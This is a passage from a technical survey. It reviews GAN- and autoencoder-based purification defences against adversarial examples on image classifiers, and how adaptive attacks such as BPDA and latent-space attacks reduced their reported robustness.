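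They also argue that white-box attacks are difficult because the attacker has to compute gradients through all L steps of the search. As evidence, they report that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM fell from 98.8% to 94.7% when they reduced L from 200 to 25. But such a short search also reconstructs clean images badly. With 25 steps, another of their classifiers got only 92.7% of clean MNIST digits right, so the drop under attack may have little to do with gradients.

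The Carlini–Wagner attack was probably weaker than it should have been. It left the undefended MNIST classifier with 14.1% accuracy, whereas Meng and Chen report 0% for the same type of attack on their own classifier.

Adversarial training was also not tested in its strongest form, since training on FGSM images gives little protection against stronger attacks. In Song and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on FGSM images had 7% accuracy against the iterated attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 32% for one trained on images from the iterated attack.

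In the black-box tests on MNIST, Defense-GAN scored between 88% and 94% across eight combinations of classifier and substitute, while MagNet scored between 46% and 76%. Adversarial training beat Defense-GAN on two of the four classifiers, scoring 97% to 98%, but scored as low as 11% on one of the others. Defense-GAN was the most consistent of the three, at least against a single-step attacker who didn't know about it.

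Projection also works less well against larger perturbations. With 400 search steps, accuracy under the black-box attack fell from 98.6% at ε = 0.1 to 93.1% at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Searching for too long

A longer search finds a closer match to the image, but if the image was attacked, that match can include the perturbation. The table shows how the number of steps affected accuracy on MNIST, with ten restarts and a classifier trained on reconstructed images. The attack is black-box FGSM with ε = 0.3.

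| Steps per restart (L) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With more steps, accuracy on clean images keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked images peaks at around 400 steps and then falls. This is probably because the early steps match the overall shape of the digit, which removes most of the error. Later steps reduce the small differences that remain, and on an attacked image many of those come from the perturbation.

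The exact projection is therefore not the best choice for removing a perturbation. A search that stops early leaves out some of the perturbation that the generator could have reproduced. But the best stopping point depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to choose without knowing the attack. The results for Fashion-MNIST are less clear. Accuracy under attack rose to 55.2% at 800 steps and was 53.4% at 1,600, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

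Some of the Fashion-MNIST results are also hard to believe. At 1,600 steps, the classifier trained on reconstructions got 96.4% of clean images right, while the best undefended classifier in the paper scored 93.5% on the originals. Projection can only discard information about an image. Training on reconstructions might help a classifier generalise, but a gain this large would need an explanation.

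Restarts had a larger effect than extra steps. With 100 steps per start, accuracy on attacked MNIST digits rose from 53.3% with one start to 82.0% with five, 89.6% with ten and 94.6% with twenty. With one start, accuracy was only 70.4% even on clean digits, so much of the loss came from the search rather than the attack. Restarts also seem to be a better use of computation. For the same 2,000 updates, twenty starts of 100 steps gave 94.6% accuracy under attack, while ten starts of 200 steps gave 92.1%. Unlike extra steps, extra restarts showed no sign of bringing the perturbation back, though the tests stopped at twenty.

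### Other ways to purify an image

Several defences from the same period also try to move an attacked image back towards normal data, but without searching a GAN's latent space. MagNet and PixelDefend, like Defense-GAN, learn only from clean images. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) and *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) instead train a network on pairs of attacked and clean images.

| Defence | Model | Training data | What happens to a new image |
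|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | GAN | clean images | a search replaces it with the closest generator output found |
| MagNet | autoencoders | clean images | detectors may reject it; otherwise an autoencoder reconstructs it |
| PixelDefend | PixelCNN, which computes probabilities | clean images | each pixel moves to a more likely value within a fixed limit |
| APE-GAN | generator that takes an image as input | attacked and clean pairs | the generator outputs a cleaned version in one pass |
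| Defense-VAE | variational autoencoder | attacked and clean pairs | the encoder and decoder output a cleaned version in one pass |

MagNet treats large and small perturbations differently. Its detectors reject an image that is too far from its reconstruction or, on CIFAR-10, one whose class probabilities change too much when an autoencoder reconstructs it. Images that pass the detectors go through the reformer, an autoencoder trained on clean images, and the classifier receives the reformer's output.

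Meng and Chen describe their reformer, an autoencoder, as moving images towards the manifold of normal examples. But the MNIST version compresses 784 pixels only to 588 numbers, and the CIFAR-10 version doesn't reduce the size of the image at all. So the argument that projection removes noise by discarding dimensions hardly applies to the reformer, which probably works more like a learnt smoothing filter.

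Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, MagNet was correct on at least 92% of attacked MNIST digits and 75% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, counting a rejected image as correct. Some of the tests were easy. The FGSM attacks on MNIST had perturbation budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, and the undefended classifier still got over 91% of those images right.

Meng and Chen report that accuracy fell to almost zero when the attacker knew the reformer. To counter this, they trained eight autoencoders and chose one at random for each image, which brought accuracy back to about 81%. This is roughly what one would expect if the attacker targets one autoencoder and guesses wrong seven times out of eight. Meng and Chen didn't test an attack on all eight together, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon reported that the defence fails.

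PixelDefend uses a model that can compute the probability of an image, which a GAN cannot. PixelCNN goes through the image in a fixed order and predicts each pixel value from those before it, so the probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

PixelDefend aims to find the most probable image within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the input. Finding it exactly is too hard to compute, so Song and colleagues use a greedy method that visits the pixels in order and gives each one the most likely value within the limit, given the values already chosen. The limit on CIFAR-10 was 16 out of 255. Because no pixel can change by more than this, PixelDefend can't turn a shoe into a shirt, as a failed GAN search might. But its output isn't guaranteed to be likely under the model.

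On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, PixelDefend raised accuracy against the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%, and to about 70% when combined with adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. Song and colleagues thought a direct attack on the whole system would be difficult because gradients vanish in PixelCNN, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

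APE-GAN keeps the discriminator but trains the generator to turn an image altered by FGSM back into the clean original. The generator's loss combines the squared pixel difference from the original with a term that rewards it for fooling the discriminator. The method needs no search, but its output doesn't have to come from a fixed latent distribution of normal images.

Shen and colleagues attacked the classifier without taking the generator into account. APE-GAN reduced the error rate under FGSM from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST, from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet, while raising the error rate on clean images by about one percentage point or less. On MNIST, it did worse against attacks that change only a few pixels, unlike FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel. The error rate was 27.0% for the ℓ0 version of Carlini–Wagner and 38.6% for another sparse attack.

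Shen and colleagues also warn that one can't save the attacked images as ordinary picture files, because rounding each pixel to one of 256 values seriously degrades them. Rounding alone would evidently have weakened some of the perturbations, so removing those is weak evidence that the defence is strong.

Defense-VAE uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder maps each image to a distribution of latent codes, and training keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian. Li and Ji made 12 attacked copies of every training image, using three attacks with four settings each, and trained the network to output the clean original. Only some versions of Defense-VAE had a higher average accuracy than Defense-GAN in their white-box tests, although they present the method as more accurate. The basic version averaged 94.9% on MNIST and 79.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 97.4% and 82.6% for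 Defense-GAN. Training the whole system together, including the classifier, raised Defense-VAE's averages to 97.6% and 86.3%. Defense-VAE was also trained on the same three attacks used in the tests, whereas Defense-GAN was trained on none of them.

Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, reimplemented Defense-VAE and tested it on MNIST against six attacks, three of which it had not been trained on. Accuracy was between 96% and 98% for all six. It was 97.3% for PGD, one of the three new attacks, so the network had learnt to remove more than the exact perturbations it trained on. But all six attacks altered pixels, and an attack that instead searched the latent space reduced accuracy to 44%.

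## Does the defence hold when the attacker knows about it?

Defense-GAN fails against an attacker who knows how it works. Samangouei and colleagues measured accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% in their white-box tests on MNIST. Other researchers later reduced accuracy to 55% and then to 3% with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. PixelDefend, MagNet and APE-GAN also failed against adaptive attacks.

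### Why the original tests missed working attacks

Samangouei and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks in their white-box tests, and they count the difficulty of passing a gradient back through the 200 steps of the search as a strength of the defence. But that difficulty can also keep these attacks from finding perturbations that would work.

Over so many steps, the gradient can become useless. In plain gradient descent, the effect of the image x on the final code is a sum with one term for each step, and every later step multiplies that term by a matrix. If each matrix shrinks the term by a tenth, the first of 200 terms falls to less than a billionth of its original size. If each matrix enlarges it by a tenth, the term grows more than 170 million times. The defence also keeps only the best of ten restarts, so a tiny change to x can change which restart it keeps, and the gradient does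 not reflect the resulting jump in the output.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's low success rates against Defense-GAN show that it failed to find images that would have fooled the classifier. The attack penalises distortion but sets no limit on it, so an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with an ordinary 7. A working attack should therefore fool any classifier on every image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, points out that the attack fooled the most vulnerable classifier behind Defense-GAN only 30% of the time, and the strongest less than 5%. The MNIST results in the final version of the Defense-GAN paper imply even lower rates, between 1% and 8%.

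The attack also ran for only 100 iterations, whereas Athalye and colleagues used up to 10,000 in their standard attacks. They argue that artificially limiting an attacker's computing time makes no sense, because merely slowing attacks down does not make a defence more robust.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences that hide useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. They distinguish three causes. An operation such as rounding may have no useful gradient, random choices may make the gradient from one run unreliable for the next, and a long chain of computations may make the gradient vanish or explode. They put Defense-GAN's long search in the last group, although its starting codes are also random.

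They also list five warning signs, each of which suggests that an attack is not working properly:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

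Defense-GAN shows at least two of these signs. The unlimited attack often failed, and black-box FGSM lowered accuracy more than white-box FGSM did. A defence that shows none of the signs can still mask its gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes defences that generally pass these checks but may still have this problem.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

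### Attacking without the true gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an evaluator test a defence that has no usable gradient. The evaluator runs each image through the real defence, but computes the gradient as if the defence were a simpler function. For a defence that purifies images, the simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged, because purification should change a normal image very little. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors tend to matter less than the general direction.

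The two-dimensional example, where the generator's range is a line in the direction u, shows why BPDA can work. The classifier's own gradient points along u + 3v. Projection removes the v part of every step but leaves the u part, so enough steps in this direction still change the label. The resulting perturbation is about 3.2 long, although one of length 1 along u would be enough. BPDA can therefore show that a defence fails while overstating how much distortion an attacker needs.

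When a defence makes random choices, evaluators average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. A perturbation that works against one draw may fail against the next, and averaging favours perturbations that work against most of them.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, with perturbations of at most about 8/255. BPDA replaces PixelDefend with an approximation when computing the gradient. When they also used the approximation in the forward pass, the attack was completely ineffective.

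Athalye and colleagues also found that combining PixelDefend with adversarial training made the classifier no more robust than adversarial training alone. In their tests, a classifier adversarially trained with PGD still had 47% accuracy at the same limit on perturbation size, and they could not disprove the claims made for this defence.

### Adversarial examples within the generator's range

An evaluator can also avoid the search altogether by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. The gradient then passes through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues did this on MNIST, using a Wasserstein GAN and a classifier that was 99.3% accurate on clean digits. For each image x, they looked for a code z that minimises

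‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is lower when the classifier is closer to a wrong answer, and c balances the two terms.

Athalye and colleagues found an on-manifold adversarial example for every image they tried. The average ℓ2 distortion was about 2.1, compared with about 1.45 without the defence, an increase by a factor of 1.46. (They report 0.0027 and 0.0019 because they divide the norm by the 784 pixels.) The increase is well below the factor of 2.5 expected if the generator's range were flat, randomly oriented and 128-dimensional.

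An exact projection would leave these images unchanged, so the classifier would mislabel them. Athalye and colleagues therefore say that Defense-GAN would have 0% accuracy if its projection were exact.

Yet the images often failed to fool the real Defense-GAN, partly because of errors in its own search. The search usually stops at an imperfect match, so the classifier receives a slightly different image. The attack had also kept distortion as low as possible, which probably left many images just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label.

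Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defence with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%. The successful attacks had a maximum normalised distortion of 0.0051, which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 4.0. This is nearly three times the average needed to fool the undefended classifier, but less than half of the 8.4 that FGSM can reach with the original tests' budget of ε = 0.3. A distortion of 4.0 is therefore a fair budget for attacking a defence that was claimed to withstand those tests.

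BPDA may have worked less well here than against PixelDefend because its approximation is less accurate for a GAN. PixelDefend's output always stays close to its input, but a small change to the input can make a GAN's search over latent codes return quite a different digit.

### From 55% to 3%

In the 2019 version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues solved the part that Athalye and colleagues had left open. They started from their Invert and Classify procedure, which projects an image and rejects it if the reconstruction is at least η away. Suppose the procedure accepts both a real image x and an attacked image x′ that are at most ε apart. Then the reconstruction G(z) is within η of x, and G(z′) is within η of x′, so by the triangle inequality the two reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart.

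Any successful attack on such a defence therefore implies that the generator can make two images this close together that the classifier treats differently. Jalal and colleagues search for such pairs of codes directly:

maximise L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Here C is the classifier and L measures how much its two outputs differ. If even the worst pair gave similar outputs, no attack within the budget could have much effect, however badly the defence's search performed. But finding a pair with very different outputs does not prove that a real attack exists, because neither image has to be near a real image. Jalal and colleagues call the attack "overpowered" because it can choose both images, whereas a real attacker has to start from a given one.

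To attack Defense-GAN fairly, Jalal and colleagues fixed x as a digit from the MNIST test set and searched for a single code z whose image G(z) was within the perturbation budget. Their attack is close to the on-manifold attack of Athalye and colleagues but differs in two important ways. First, they averaged the classifier's loss over random noise added to G(z), so that the image would probably still be misclassified after Defense-GAN's imperfect search shifted it slightly. Second, they aimed for the strongest misclassification within the budget instead of the smallest distortion, which allows the image to move well past the classifier's boundary.

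Accuracy fell to 3% with 20,000 search steps and 20 restarts, the settings that Jalal and colleagues say produced the 55% result. It fell to 5% with the original 200 steps and ten restarts. The shorter search returns more variable reconstructions, so they tried several noise levels for each image. The attack does not need a gradient through the defence's search, so Samangouei and colleagues' argument that one is hard to compute does not apply.

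Accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on how robust a defence really is. The gap between 55% and 3% shows that even specialists in breaking defences had set this limit far too high.

The comparison is a little uncertain because Jalal and colleagues say that 0.0051 was the average distortion in the BPDA attack, while Athalye and colleagues describe it as the maximum. Jalal and colleagues used it as their own maximum, so if it was the average, the newer attack succeeded under a tighter limit. An ℓ2 change of 4.0 within the generator's range may make some digits look different to people too, so the 3% may somewhat exaggerate how often the attack fools the classifier on a digit that people still read correctly.

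The evidence from photographs is weaker. Jalal and colleagues also tested Invert and Classify on CelebA faces, with a classifier that labelled them as male or female. In 57% of the pairs of generated faces that met their distance limit, the two faces received different labels. They list an accuracy of 0% for the defended classifier under this attack, but say that none of the pairs changed the label after the images went through the complete defence. The 0% probably refers to the classifier's response to the generated faces themselves. Under standard attacks, the defended classifier was 62% to 82% accurate, compared with 84% on clean faces. The CelebA tests show that a generator can make very similar faces that the classifier labels differently, but not that an attacker can reliably use them against the complete defence.

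### MagNet and APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner had already broken two related defences in 2017. MagNet was claimed to resist attackers who know the classifier and that MagNet protects it, but not the weights of MagNet's autoencoders. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders and looked for images that fooled all of them. These images usually fooled the real MagNet too, because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained for the same task. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder for each image therefore did not help.

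APE-GAN was easier to break. Its generator has an ordinary gradient, so Carlini and Wagner could treat the generator and classifier as one network and run their existing attack on it. The table gives the average ℓ2 distortion over the first 1,000 test images when the attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Defence | Dataset | Success rate | Distortion without defence | Distortion with defence |
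|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The attack had no limit on distortion, so the success rates alone are a poor measure of APE-GAN's robustness, and the distortion an attacker needs is a better one. APE-GAN raised it by only 6% on MNIST. The largest relative increase was 67%, for APE-GAN on CIFAR-10, but the perturbation was still small.

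Carlini and Wagner also measured how far the attacked images were from the originals. The average distance was 4.3 before APE-GAN processed them and 5.8 afterwards. Both numbers are larger than the averages in the table, so they must come from other attacked images or use another scale. The increase still suggests that the attack used the generator to help fool the classifier. Faint lines in the attacked image also became more pronounced after processing.

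### What the attacks do not refute

Neither Athalye and colleagues nor Jalal and colleagues dispute Defense-GAN's black-box results on MNIST, so projection could still be of some use against an attacker who is careless or who reuses images made for another system.

But this protection is limited even when the attacker does not know about the defence. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites tests in which MagNet did worse against an attack that keeps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (the ℓ1 norm) small. Samangouei and colleagues' black-box tests used only FGSM, so they provide little evidence about other attacks.

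Keeping the defence's weights secret may not help much either. Carlini and Wagner got past MagNet by attacking copies they had trained themselves, and an attacker could likewise train another GAN on the same kind of data. The Defense-GAN evaluations did not test whether images that fool such a copy would also fool the original.

The results put the burden of proof on the defender, because no number of failed attacks can establish a claim of robustness that one successful attack would refute. They do not prove that every defence based on a generative model must fail.

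### What an adaptive test involves

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility". Researchers have tuned existing attacks to existing defences, so an attack with its default settings may well fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. The paper recommends working out why an attack fails and changing it accordingly. For Defense-GAN, where the obstacle is the long search, that means using attacks that avoid the search.

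Athalye and colleagues recommend that researchers who test several attacks count an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the test images, reporting them separately gives 50% accuracy for each, but accuracy is 0% against an attacker who tries both.

An inventor's own adaptive attack may not be enough to show that a defence holds. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Passing a standard set of attacks is therefore weak evidence for a new kind of defence. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based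 AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that detectors of AI-generated images that rely on reconstruction error also fail against attacks aimed at them.

### Later papers that still report high accuracy

Some papers still present Defense-GAN as a working defence. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, report that it keeps 96.6% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM, 95.8% under PGD and 96.5% under Carlini–Wagner. They describe the attacks as white-box, but computed them on the classifier without the defence. The results therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about Defense-GAN, and do not contradict the 3% and 5% that Jalal and colleagues found.

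Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 8.5% to 9.6% for Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The GAN probably reconstructed the photographs so badly that the classifier could no longer recognise them. The attacks are a less likely cause, since accuracy was nearly the same for each one.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence in the same way. Like APE-GAN, it trains a generator on pairs of attacked and clean images and cleans each new image in one pass, so the attack that broke APE-GAN would be an obvious test for it. Their CIFAR-10 results are also a warning sign, because the classifier gets 89.6% of clean images right but 94.6% of images that have gone through an FGSM attack and then the defence. One possible explanation is that a network trained on many FGSM perturbations could learn to recover the correct label from them, since FGSM normally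 uses that label to compute them. An attacker who knew about the defence would have no reason to leave that information in the perturbation.

Stanly, Selvaraj and Paul (2026), in *HQMSGAN*, also compare Defense-GAN with their own method, which combines a GAN with a simulated quantum circuit. They too compute every attack on the classifier alone. Even so, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, their defence raised average accuracy only from 84.9% to 86.6% under FGSM and from 69.4% to 71.9% under PGD. They criticise another GAN-based defence for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but the only weaknesses they name in Defense-GAN are unstable training and difficult tuning. In its discussion of GAN-based defences, *AEGIS* (2026) lists heavy computation, flawed reconstructions and trouble with adversarial patches, but it also omits the adaptive attacks that had broken Defense-GAN years earlier.

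## Why do adversarial examples survive the projection?

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 3, and the classifier still gets it wrong after projection. There are three possible causes. The generator's closest match may be a clear 3 that the classifier misclassifies. If the generator can produce images that aren't real digits, the closest match may be one of these, perhaps half 3 and half 8. Or the search may have missed the closest match. The first problem calls for a better classifier, the second for a better generator and the third for a better search.

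### Classifier errors on real data

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied errors on the data manifold itself. They made a dataset called FONTS by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Because they wrote the program that generates the images, they knew the manifold exactly.

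Let x be an image with true label y. Stutz and colleagues call another image x̃ on the manifold an on-manifold adversarial example for x if the classifier f mislabels it although y is still its most probable label:

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

Here p is the true distribution of the data, so the condition excludes cases where the attacker has really turned one letter into another. Images that meet the condition could turn up in ordinary data, so Stutz and colleagues argue that mislabelling them is a failure to generalise.

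Their experiments support this. They trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. As the test error fell, attacks confined to the manifold succeeded less often, while PGD attacks that could leave the manifold succeeded about as often as before. This suggests that projection has an advantage, at least in principle, because more training data would make a classifier behind an exact projection more robust but would do little for an undefended one.

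Stutz and colleagues also projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto the FONTS manifold, and almost always recovered the original image. This is weaker support for Defense-GAN than it seems, because they fixed the typeface and the correct letter, which a defender doesn't know, and searched only over the shift, shear, scale and rotation. Projection onto a flat six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space would also remove about 91% of the length of random noise.

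For real images, they approximated the manifold by training a separate VAE-GAN, which combines a variational autoencoder with a discriminator, for each class. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was clear on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, but weaker on Fashion-MNIST. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples did not look realistic. It is therefore hard to tell on real images whether an error comes from the classifier or the generator.

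### Rare errors close to almost every input

A classifier can make almost no errors on real data and still have a misclassified point close to nearly every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this with two classes of points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3.

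"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network to classify points from two concentric spheres, using 50 million points, and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. It then ran an attack that rescales the point after every step so that it stays on its own sphere. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Projection would not help here, since these adversarial examples are already on the manifold.

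A theorem explains how rare errors can be so close. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. For a given μ, the errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a single cap around one pole. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. The cap therefore has to reach almost down to the equator to cover even a small share of the sphere. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most about

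Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21.

Errors are avoidable in this task, however. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and with unlimited data it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. These misplacements cancel out for a random point, which has a little of its length along every axis. An attacker can still cause an error by moving the point towards an axis where the boundary is misplaced.

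*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect classifier for the spheres, which also resists attacks. It uses the fact that two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two random points on the outer sphere are usually farther apart.

The theorem explains much less about real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A classifier could therefore be far more robust than this network without being more accurate.

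### Unrealistic images in the generator's range

*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) argues that the shape of a generator's latent space can force it to produce unrealistic images. Suppose the data consist of 3s and 8s with nothing in between, and the latent codes come from a single Gaussian. If the code moves in a straight line from one that gives a 3 to one that gives an 8, a continuous generator has to change the image gradually, so somewhere along the way it produces an image that is neither.

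Their theorem states this in terms of the regions where the data and the generator each have a probability density of at least some threshold λ*. It assumes that each class lies on its own bounded manifold, that the manifolds do not touch, and that each observed point is a manifold point plus noise. The manifolds must also be far enough apart, relative to the noise, that the data's region splits into separate parts for the different classes. The generator must be continuous, with codes drawn from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than there are manifolds. Under these assumptions, the generator's region has a different number of parts from the data's region. As a corollary, some point between the classes has a density of at least λ* under the generator but not under the data.

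The proof has a gap because it assumes that the generator maps a region of high density in latent space to a region of high density in the output. A generator can stretch latent space, which lowers the density. For example, suppose z is a number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and G(z) = tanh(1000z). Nearly all outputs are very close to −1 or +1, and the density at 0 is only about 0.0004 because G is so steep there. The region where the output density exceeds 0.01 therefore has two separate parts, even though z comes from a single Gaussian.

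A continuous generator with a connected latent space still has a connected range, so it can produce points between the classes, even if it rarely does. These points are a problem for Defense-GAN because its search can find outputs that random sampling would rarely produce. In the example, the code for the output 0 is z = 0, which is the most probable code.

Jang and colleagues tested their argument with normalising flows, rather than GANs, on three sets of points in the plane: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals and two concentric circles. The class-ignorant models drew their codes from one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. The class-aware models had one Gaussian per class and trained each on its own class. The regions where the class-ignorant models had a density of at least 0.01 included bridges between the classes, while the class-aware models generally kept the classes separate.

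To test projection, they moved points a distance of 0.2 straight off the true curves and measured how far each projection landed from the original point.

| Dataset | Average error, class-ignorant | Average error, class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

The class-ignorant models had an average error well above 0.2, so projection often did more harm than the perturbation. Class-aware training reduced the error by 71% to 77%. Some of this improvement probably came from the search, because the class-aware version also started a search in each class. But when Jang and colleagues gave both versions the same number of starts in a further test, the class-aware version still produced decision boundaries that looked closer to the ideal ones.

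Separate Gaussians make codes between the classes rarer but do not remove them. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so an unconstrained search of latent space can still reach these codes.

There is less evidence that class-aware training helps on images. Morlock and Wang added class information to a variational autoencoder for MNIST, either by penalising outputs that the classifier mislabelled or by pulling the codes of each class into a cluster. Both changes improved accuracy against all six standard attacks. But under the latent-space attack of Jalal and colleagues, the class-aware models had accuracies between 38.6% and 43.5%, below the plain model's 44.4%. The experiment did not directly test the theorem, because training still pulled the codes towards a single Gaussian. The attack also turned some digits into convincing examples of another class, in one case with an ℓ2 change of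 3.8, so the classifier was not always wrong to change its prediction.

### An attack that differentiates through the inversion

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, examined what Defense-GAN's projections look like when an attack succeeds. To do so, they built an attack that estimates how the search's answer z* changes when the image changes. The exact formula requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives at every step. Differentiating through the whole search also takes a lot of computation, and the gradient is likely to vanish.

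Their inversion attack first finds z* in the usual way, then takes five steps uphill, away from z*, and five steps back down. It differentiates only through the five downhill steps, which takes far less computation than differentiating through the whole search. Chen and colleagues prove that the result approximates the true gradient if z* is optimal, the steps are small enough and the detour stays close to z*.

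The attack then changes the image x′ to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ · max(0, h_y − h_y′)

where x is the original image, h_y and h_y′ are the scores for the correct and the wrong class, and λ balances the two terms. It runs once from the clean image and once from an adversarial example within the generator's range, and keeps the less distorted result. An encoder supplies a starting code for each search, which makes the whole attack about twice as fast as BPDA.

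BPDA works well against Defense-GAN only if the reconstruction G(z*) is close to x′. Chen and colleagues compared their attack with BPDA on 100 MNIST images, all 3s or 5s, and 100 CIFAR-10 images, all planes or horses. Theirs reduced accuracy more at the same distortion on both datasets. The table gives the average ℓ2 distortion on MNIST for three sizes of latent code.

| Numbers in the latent code | Inversion attack | BPDA |
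|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 |

Pixel values ran from −1 to 1 in these tests. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the new attack needed a distortion of about 2.8 to 2.9, and BPDA needed 3.6 to 5.8. BPDA did worst when the generator had a short code, because such a generator cannot closely match the attacked image. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA worked as well as it did for Athalye and colleagues because their generator's code had 128 numbers.

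Many of the projections were ambiguous images that belonged to neither class. Chen and colleagues conclude that the latent space has "holes", codes from which the generator produces images unlike real data. The projections show that the generator can produce unrealistic digits, but the attack also makes such images more likely. It searches for the smallest distortion that changes the label, so it tends to stop near the classifier's boundary between a 3 and a 5.

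They tried to keep the search out of the holes by penalizing codes whose entries do not look like draws from a standard Gaussian, but the generator still produced unrealistic images. The argument about connected ranges may explain why. Nearly all random codes have about the same length, and the codes of exactly that length form a connected sphere. If some of them give 3s and others give 5s, a path along the sphere from one to the other must pass through codes for images in between. The penalty may not exclude these codes, because they can still look like ordinary Gaussian draws.

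Chen and colleagues nevertheless judge Defense-GAN's protection to be comparable to that of adversarial training. They based this on small tests with two classes, where an attacker has only one wrong label to aim for, and a better attack might need less distortion. Their view is also compatible with the 3% accuracy that Jalal and colleagues measured on all ten digits, because that attack allowed a distortion of 4.0, well above the average of 2.8 that Chen and colleagues needed.

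### Searches that end in the wrong place

Jang and colleagues' plots of individual searches show how a poor starting point can make projection fail. In one, the search started on the wrong half-moon and got stuck there. In another, it crossed a bridge between the half-moons and ended at a point on neither. Trying more starting points would probably have fixed the first search, but it cannot remove the bridge.

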